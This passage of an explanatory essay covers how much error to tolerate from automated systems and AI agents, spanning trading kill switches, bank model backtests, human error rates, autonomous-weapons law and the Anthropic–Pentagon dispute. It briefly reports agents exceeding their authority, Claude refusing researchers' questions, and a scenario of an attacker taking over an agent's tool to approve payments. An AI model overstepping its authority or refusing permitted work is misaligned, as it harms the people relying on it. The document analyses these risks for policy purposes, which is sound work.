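But limits also fail, and a firm has to know how often, just as a grid operator has to know how often protective relays fail. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms currently leave certain types of order out of their price controls, set unreasonable thresholds or let a trading venue choose their limits.

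### Stopping trades that have started

If a mistaken order passes these checks, the next safeguard is a kill function, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. EU rules require firms to be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, on every trading venue. *Kill functionality* (2017), published by the EU markets authority ESMA, calls this essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm or trader sent each order, and to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

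A kill function limits losses only after someone uses it. If Knight had stopped its router after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at its average rate of loss. A kill function also cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought.

Circuit breakers stop the whole market. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* describes the US version, which is triggered by falls in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

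These thresholds are too high to catch most errors by a single firm. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks without setting off a market-wide halt. In Europe, a major share index fell just over 4% within five minutes after Citigroup began selling.

Fixed thresholds can also go out of date. The SEC approved the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the previous year's crash. The lower of the two thresholds halted trading if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was about 12% at the time but less than 4% by early 1997, when the index was near 7,000. The SEC raised the thresholds that year, and today's version uses percentages. Citigroup similarly loosened an important control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and did not check afterwards whether the new setting was still suitable.

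### Capital and the backtest for risk models

Banks also hold capital to absorb the losses that other controls do not prevent. Many large banks calculate part of this capital with their own models, so regulators test how often the models are wrong. This test is a rare example of a published error tolerance for a model.

A 99% value-at-risk model estimates an amount that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the international body that sets standards for banks, divides the results into three zones. The current version, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same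 zones but calls the middle one amber instead of yellow:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Normally none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | More capital |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | More capital automatically, or a ban on using the model |

The multiplier scales the model's estimate of risk. In 1996 it was 3 in the green zone and 4 in the red. In both versions, a bank that moves from green to red needs a third more capital for the same estimate.

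The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones in 250 days. Its probabilities show how often models of different quality would fall into each zone:

| Share of days on which losses exceed the estimate | Average exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
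| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended error rate would pass without consequence in 44% of years, while an accurate one would be questioned in about one year in nine. The committee considered an imperfect test better than relying entirely on supervisors' judgement.

Supervisors apply a looser test to individual trading desks. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, nearly five times the expected number, the bank must calculate the desk's capital by a standard formula. A day on which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by leaving out difficult days.

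The model in the backtest only estimates risk, and an exception means that the day's loss exceeded the estimate, which will sometimes happen even if the model is perfect. The backtest therefore doesn't justify letting an AI agent get 1% of its trades wrong. The count of exceptions also ignores their size. A loss $1 above the estimate and a loss $1 billion above it each count as one exception, although supervisors may treat the larger one more seriously. However, the principle of increasing the consequences gradually as errors accumulate does apply to agents.

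### Impact tolerances

British regulators limit disruption as well as financial loss. Banks and other large financial firms must identify their important services, such as customer payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the maximum disruption, usually stated as a length of time, that the firm can allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. Since the end of March 2025, regulators have required firms to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

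Firms must assume that a disruption will happen and plan how to recover from it. If a bank's tolerance for disruption to payments is 24 hours and an agent corrupts the payment records, the bank needs to restore the service within a day, perhaps from a backup or by processing the most urgent payments manually. The limit applies to the length of each disruption, however often the agent fails, so ten failures of two hours each would be within it, while a single failure of 30 hours would exceed it.

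### What supervisors have said about AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, financial supervisors mostly relied on existing rules for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan additional rules for AI. In the United States, the brokerage regulator warned firms in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act without human approval or go beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and restrict what they can do.

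The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned about the market as a whole, and warned in April 2025 that firms using the same few models might take similar positions and respond to stress in the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has also drawn attention to the industry's dependence on a small number of AI suppliers.

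The clearest official support for limiting the loss came from cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026, agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Its recommendations include:

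- giving each agent only the access it needs for its task
- limiting how quickly it can use resources
- keeping the means to return to an earlier, working version
- requiring a person's approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions these are.

In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. Narrower permissions or a cap on payments would have limited the loss, but making the agent more accurate would not have prevented it.

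The agencies also advise against relying on measured error rates, because they consider current tests of agents' security so incomplete that reliable validation is nearly impossible. A firm that cannot establish how often an agent will fail can still limit how much the agent can spend. But the agencies do not consider containment sufficient for every use. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of what banks might want them to do.

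### Harm that nobody can reverse

Refunds and cancellations do not help if the harm is permanent. A bank may be unable to recover money that an agent has sent to a fraudster, and a family may lose a house to another buyer if an agent wrongly refuses their mortgage. Errors may also harm people outside the firm. Some investors got worse prices because of Knight's trades, and the $460 million does not include their losses.

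Defenders of this approach reply that firms can treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. A bank could let an agent make small card purchases, which it can usually refund, but hold any transfer to a new account for a day. The delay gives the bank or the customer time to cancel a mistaken transfer that would otherwise be permanent.

This is a good answer for most payments, though customers would have to accept slower transfers. It does not help if the action cannot wait or the harm is a death. A firm could limit how many people one error might kill, but it would still need a ceiling on how often such an error may happen, like those safety engineers use.

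### Limits that trigger together

A limit that protects one firm may not protect the market. Suppose 50 firms each allow an agent to sell up to $100 million of shares a day. If one agent makes a mistake, a large market can absorb the sales. If all 50 agents use the same model and misread the same news, they can sell $5 billion, more than three times what Citigroup sold by mistake, without breaking any firm's limit.

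Loss limits can add to selling. Many firms reduce their positions when losses reach a set level. If many sell at once, prices fall further and push other firms over their limits. Automated selling and the withdrawal of buyers had similar effects in the US "flash crash" of 2010.

Capital rules can have this effect as well. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision recognised that a sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions at once. It allowed supervisors to respond differently in such cases, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Without this allowance, many banks would need more capital just when markets were falling, and a bank can reduce the capital it needs by selling assets.

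Defenders can point out that circuit breakers exist for this purpose and do not depend on any one firm's judgement. A halt gives people time to check whether the news or the models are wrong. But it does not remove the reason for selling, and prices may fall again when trading resumes. Regulators would also need to know which firms use the same models, and a firm's own limits do not show this.

### Errors too small for any limit

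Errors too small to notice individually can also add up to a large loss. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices a day and overpays 5% of them by $40 each. No payment looks unusual and the daily total barely changes, but the firm loses about $730,000 a year. A limit low enough to stop the overpayments would also stop most of the correct payments.

Firms can easily find frequent errors like these by checking a random sample, provided the person checking can recognise them. If 5% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain ten errors on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 10,000.

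Lending is more difficult because when an agent refuses a loan, the bank may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Each wrongful refusal loses the bank only a little profit, so a limit on losses would not reveal a problem even if the agent had refused thousands of creditworthy people. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to grant some of the loans the agent would have refused, or have people review a sample of the refusals. Both methods measure the agent's error rate, so the bank would still need to decide what rate was acceptable.

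## Asking only that the machine err less than people

A bank can decide how much error to accept from a lending agent by looking at the record of the loan officers who used to make the decisions. This standard would allow the agent to do a good deal of harm, as long as it did less than they did.

### The cost of waiting

If a bank, utility or army rejects a machine that errs less than people do, people keep doing the work, and the institution accepts their extra mistakes and, in some fields, the extra deaths.

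Suppose a firm's staff make a million decisions a year and get one in 100 wrong. A machine that gets one in 200 wrong is available now, and a version that gets one in 1,000 wrong will be ready in three years. If the firm waits for the better version, its staff will make 15,000 more errors than the available machine would have. The firm could install the first machine now and still replace it later.

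Researchers have developed this argument most fully for self-driving cars. RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect (described in Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021, *How safe is safe enough?*). Some of the gain would come from using data the cars collect on the road to improve them. An agent in a grid control room would learn more slowly about emergencies, because they are rare.

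### How often people err

The comparison requires a figure for human error. Nuclear engineers have estimated such figures for decades, and the best-known collection is a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. In medicine, Knowable Magazine gives an average error rate of 3% to 5% for people reading diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

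| Error | Estimated frequency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control from a group of similar, labelled ones | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 |
| Control-room crew failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to near certainty |
| The same crew failing to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

The table gives Swain and Guttmann's figures. They relied heavily on their own judgement, because data from working plants were scarce.

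Estimates of human error also vary greatly with conditions. SPAR-H, a later method for US nuclear plants, starts from an error probability of one in 100 for a diagnosis. The analyst multiplies this by five if the operator is under extreme stress and by ten if there is barely enough time, so the estimated probability is one in two when both apply.

A machine that misdiagnosed one event in 20 would therefore be worse than a calm operator and much better than a hurried one. The weakness of the comparative view is that it allows the most machine error in emergencies, when people perform worst and errors do the most damage. An agent that misdiagnosed four emergencies in ten would beat the hurried operator, but a planner who had to keep blackouts below a set limit would accept neither and would add protection that didn't depend on the agent or the operator.

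### Operators' errors in blackouts

Human errors have contributed to some of the largest blackouts. On 14 August 2003, an analyst at the organisation monitoring the grid in the US Midwest turned off the automatic trigger for a program that checks the grid's condition. The analyst fixed a fault in the program, then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. That afternoon, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Other causes included overgrown trees and failed alarm software at an Ohio utility.

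On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona missed a step in a switching procedure, which disconnected a major transmission line. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power. Federal investigators found that operators had not kept the grid able to withstand the loss of one line. An AI agent that disconnected the line would have caused the same blackout.

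These cases show how much harm human errors can do, but not how often people make them. To calculate a rate, investigators would also need a count of the switching steps that technicians complete correctly, which utilities do not routinely publish.

### Mistaken targets in war

The figures for war are worse. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that friendly fire had killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24% of US combat deaths, whereas military planners had long assumed about 2%. The share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. It is also a share of deaths, so it is not directly comparable to the share of attacks in which a machine picks the wrong target.

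Estimates of harm to civilians vary even more. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 air strikes in Iraq. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians. Their sample came from a few areas, and some of the deaths may have occurred in attacks on the intended target. Still, a machine that killed civilians in one strike in 50 would do so about three times as often as people by the coalition's count, but only a tenth as often by the journalists'.

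The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how such a mistake can happen when people make every decision. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack and followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing the driver was carrying explosives for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation and was carrying water containers. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

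The Pentagon at first defended the strike but admitted the mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. The drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that a machine would not have felt the pressure that followed the airport bombing and might have noticed the child. But the mistake began when people misjudged the car, and a machine given the same intelligence could have misjudged it too.

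### Arkin's argument for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, notably in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He began with soldiers' record, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

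Arkin expected robots to do better for several reasons:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It does not act out of fear, anger or revenge.
- It can combine information from more sensors, and do so faster than a person.
- It need not distort new information to fit what it already expects. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing.

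Arkin also proposed a component called an ethical governor, which would check each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any attack that broke one. He did not expect robots to be perfect, and supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met the required standard.

The point about self-protection is persuasive, since a commander can risk losing a robot to avoid killing a civilian. The point about expectations is weaker for current AI, because a model that learns from data also learns what to expect and may misread an unusual scene. The governor has a similar limitation, because a rule against attacking civilians does not help if the system has already classified a water container as a bomb.

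Arkin's claim is a prediction about error rates, so evidence could confirm or refute it. That evidence would have to include how often soldiers misidentify targets in comparable conditions. Two counts of that kind can differ widely, as the estimates from Iraq show.

### Speed and delay in US policy

US military policy in 2026 used parts of the comparative argument, especially the part about delay.

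The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine bases its case for autonomy on speed, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. It warns that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and notes that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine covers reducing civilian harm as well, and the Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent some mistakes, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

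The argument that armies need machines to keep up with faster adversaries differs from the argument that machines err less than people. An army that expects to lose to a faster enemy might accept a machine that makes more mistakes than its soldiers, and the human error rate would then no longer be the upper limit.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It gives agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI. The memorandum sets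 no error rate and does not compare machines with people.

At a special forces conference covered in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, proposed a more demanding test, which no human force has met. He could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but said people would first need confidence that it was "going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

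A memorandum signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September most explicitly treats delay as a risk, but it applies only to counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review requests for these systems must treat delays as operational risks. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov also reports that if tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the remaining paperwork continues.

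This is a reasonable correction where reviewers answer for accidents but not for attacks that a delayed system would have stopped. It could also hide errors if commanders install systems before testers find the faults. The memorandum speeds up approval but does not change the rules for using the systems.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, partly over whether current models are reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and objected to the surveillance mainly on grounds of rights.

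Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) warned that using current models in these weapons would endanger US troops and civilians.

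The government's public case was mainly about who decides. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued that operational control belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". NSPM-11 later made this general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Pentagon also maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the dispute concerned what the AI might do in future.

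On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had used two different laws:

- In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
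- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

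Reliability also came up in the Washington case, but there it meant whether the model would do what it was asked. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious motive, which the government had not shown.

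Anthropic was worried about false positives and the Pentagon about false negatives. Both are failures under NSPM-11's definition of reliability. The court decided only whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company, not whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. Amodei's comparison of the model with professional troops is a parity argument, but his statement gives no error rate for either.

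### How much error people accept

Even if a machine erred no more often than people, the public and the people who work with it might not accept it. In several studies, researchers have asked how much error people would tolerate from machines and from humans.

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed a hospital radiology department in Copenhagen after its new AI system misdiagnosed the first patient. The system looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. The researchers asked staff how often people and AI might make mistakes on this task, and compared the answers with error rates from an earlier study:

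| | Acceptable error rate (average of 44 staff) | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3% | 10% to 14% |
| AI | 6.8% | 13% |

The AI erred about as often as people but nearly twice as often as staff would accept from it. The survey was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about people first. The averages also exclude one person who would accept error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap.

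A much larger survey found no consistent gap between the error rates people accept from algorithms and from human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that assess borrowers, offenders, job applicants and health behaviour. Respondents expected the algorithms to be wrong in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept only 5% to 7%. For every task except credit scoring, half the sample was asked about human experts instead, and gave broadly similar answers. Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from people than from algorithms, while younger ones accepted about four more from algorithms. Most respondents were therefore strict with both, and would have rejected many human experts as well.

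Shariff and colleagues ran three studies on self-driving cars with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, a national survey with 1,745 usable responses, 11% of Americans said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Respondents also set high standards for human drivers of ride-sharing cars, though somewhat fewer demanded the highest levels of safety from them than from self-driving cars. Respondents' opinion of their own driving was one of the strongest predictors of their answers. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Many people would therefore reject a car that was as safe as the average driver because they believed, usually wrongly, that they drove more safely than it would.

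*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people avoided algorithms more often as the consequences of a decision became more serious. This reduced their chance of success in the most important decisions.

Yet many people change their minds when they learn the error rates. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on autonomous weapons by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, opposition turned to support when the weapons were less likely than human-operated ones to misidentify a target. Mentioning commanders' responsibility or the indignity of being killed by a machine made little difference, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. The same researchers and a colleague later extended the work to several countries. According to the center's *Does the public support the usage of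 autonomous weapons?*, earlier experiments questioned mostly Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval.

People with an eye disease gave similar answers in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, a 2026 study. They cared much more about the error rate and whether the decision was checked than about whether a person or an AI made it. They also did not mind whether the checker was human.

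### Reasons for a stricter standard

Critics of the stricter standard call it prejudice. If two surgeons had the same error rate, a hospital would not require one of them to halve it because patients found that surgeon strange. On this view, people who demand more from a machine put their own comfort ahead of the people it would have saved.

The strongest reply is that equal error rates do not always mean equal harm. A machine may act far more often than the people it replaces, and each of its errors may do more damage. To keep the total harm the same, its error rate has to be lower:

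permitted machine error rate = human error rate × (human actions ÷ machine actions) × (average harm of a human error ÷ average harm of a machine error)

Suppose officers approve 1,000 strikes a year and get one in 100 wrong. If a machine made strikes so cheap and fast that the army carried out 10,000, and each error did twice the harm, the machine could be wrong only once in 2,000 strikes without increasing the total harm. This is 20 times stricter than matching the officers' error rate, even though it gives a death the same weight whether a person or a machine causes it. The calculation is less appropriate if the extra actions do a lot of good. An agent that handles ten times as many loan applications may make more errors in total, but it also provides more people with loans.

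Shared faults are another reason. Suppose 100 control rooms face the same emergency, and each crew has an independent one in 100 chance of mishandling it. On average one crew fails, and there is almost no chance that all of them do. Now suppose copies of one agent replace the crews, and all the copies share a flaw that has a one in 200 chance of appearing. The average number of failures falls by half, but when the flaw appears, all 100 control rooms fail at once. People share faults too, through common training or, as in Kabul, a common mistaken belief, but they are rarely identical.

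Unclear responsibility is a weaker reason for demanding a lower error rate. An army can punish or retrain a soldier, whereas after a machine's error the commander, the operator and the manufacturer may blame each other. But people don't always face consequences for their errors either. For example, the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. If nobody faces consequences for a machine's errors, its makers and users have less reason to reduce them. Lawmakers can address this by deciding in advance who is liable, whereas a lower error rate would leave liability unclear.

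The charge of prejudice is most convincing when a machine does the same task as people, equally often and with similar consequences. The knee X-ray system in Copenhagen comes close, since it read the department's usual images and a specialist later checked each one. Staff there had little reason to demand fewer errors from the AI, apart from the worry that it might fail in unexpected ways. But an agent that controls many substations or directs many weapons could match the human error rate for each action and still cause the public more harm than before.

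## Requiring human judgement whatever the error rate: weapons

Weapon engineers set numbers for many kinds of malfunction:

- MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard on system safety, sorts hazards by severity and probability. In its example values, an "improbable" hazard has less than a one in a million chance of occurring. The more severe and probable the hazard, the more senior the official who must accept the risk.
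- In 2008 the Pentagon decided to stop using, after 2018, cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017.
- Under criteria dating from 1968, a US nuclear weapon may have at most a one in a billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

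No published rule appears to specify how often a weapon may attack the wrong person. An engineer could treat such an attack as a hazard under MIL-STD-882E, but the standard does not set a maximum rate for it. Many governments and humanitarian organisations think no rate would be low enough, because they believe a decision to kill someone requires a person's judgement.

### The legal standard for an attack

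The law of armed conflict judges attacks one at a time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines how its three main rules apply to autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting, or combatants who are wounded or surrendering.
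- Proportionality: forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: forces must do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Applying these rules often requires knowing why someone is doing something. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps their protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. A camera might record the same movements in both cases. A sensor may also fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one preparing to fire. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce these judgements to a formula and program it into a weapon.

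An average accuracy figure does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians, and 10,000 people come within range of its sensors:

| | Front line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 9,500 | 100 |
| Civilians present | 500 | 9,900 |
| Combatants classified as combatants | 9,405 | 99 |
| Civilians classified as combatants | 5 | 99 |
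| Share of its targets who are civilians | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2 |

The system is 99% accurate in both places, but half of the people it would attack in the town are civilians. Testers could correct for this by measuring its errors in each setting. But even a perfect classifier would not be enough, because identifying a combatant does not establish whether the explosion would kill a family next door or whether the attack is worth that harm.

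Armed forces have sometimes set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US defence secretary had to approve air strikes that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians. This threshold determined which strikes had to be referred to a superior, but it did not set a permitted rate of mistakes.

The law does not require perfection either, because it judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a violation. That standard is harder to apply when a weapon's error rate has been measured. If a commander orders 1,000 strikes with a weapon that picks the wrong person once in 100 strikes, ten wrongful attacks are foreseeable, and it is doubtful that the commander could later call them honest mistakes. A government that published a permitted rate would also have to say how many people it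 was prepared to kill by mistake, which may be another reason none has.

### Dignity, responsibility and unpredictability

An autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as a shape, a movement or a heat pattern. Critics argue that killing people this way violates their dignity even if the weapon never misidentifies anyone, because it reduces them to data and nobody considers whether each particular person should die. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026), called such killing a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology".

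Critics also argue that nobody may be responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of an "erosion of accountability", and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told UN delegates that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

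1. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to show that they intended the unlawful attack or knowingly risked it.
2. A machine has no intentions in the legal sense, and punishing it would achieve nothing.
3. The commander who activated the machine may not have intended or foreseen what it did.
4. A machine can therefore kill someone unlawfully without anyone being guilty of a crime.

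The third argument is that users cannot predict what these weapons will do. Someone who activates one does not choose, and probably does not know, whom it will strike, where or when. The ICRC therefore says that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They can do this only if the area is small and the period short. The ICRC considers such a judgement close to impossible with a weapon that continues to learn after activation, or with a complex swarm whose members interact in unexpected ways. It compares using a weapon that its user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing".

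Of these arguments, only the one about dignity is fully independent of the error rate. Better testing and tighter limits on use could make a weapon more predictable. The ICRC's concern about surrender also depends partly on the state of technology. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the ICRC's adviser based the assessment that the risk of misidentification is high on "the technology we are seeing". A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do would resolve that concern, but not the objection that no machine should decide to kill.

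### Replies to the categorical case

Governments that oppose new rules can accept much of the argument about responsibility but still reject its conclusion. The ICRC itself holds that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, that the attack begins at that moment and that the commander remains responsible for it. A court could therefore punish a commander who activated a weapon without knowing enough about how it would behave. The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient (Reuters, 2026).

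These weapons would still sometimes kill civilians after a commander had taken every reasonable precaution, and nobody would be guilty. But soldiers' honest mistakes can also leave nobody guilty, as happened after the Kabul drone strike. The argument about responsibility therefore supports strict duties for the people who test and activate these weapons more clearly than it supports a ban.

Opponents of a ban also point out that armed forces have used automatic weapons for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars by itself. Close-in defence guns on ships can shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems on tanks can stop rockets, when there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. If every shot required human judgement, a ship's crew might have to let a missile hit them.

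The ICRC replies that armed forces mostly use these systems against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The distinction is fair, but such systems still make fatal mistakes. US Patriot batteries, for example, shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The ICRC's own precedent is the landmine, which it calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. Governments first tried to limit the harm from landmines with fences, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. Most later decided these measures were not enough, and in 1997 agreed to ban mines designed to be set off by a person.

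The argument about dignity is harder to answer with examples. A sceptic can say that an artillery shell also kills people the gunner has never seen, and that victims have more reason to care about being killed than about how they were chosen. If a machine would wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, more civilians would die if soldiers had to make the decision. Defenders of the ban can reply that the gunner at least decided to fire at a particular place and time, and that some ways of treating people are wrong even if they save lives, which no test of the machine could prove or disprove.

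### Where the ICRC draws the line

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. It would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

It would not allow autonomous weapons to be used against civilian objects that temporarily serve a military purpose. Unlike a tank, which remains a military objective all day, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying only civilians when the weapon finds it in the afternoon.

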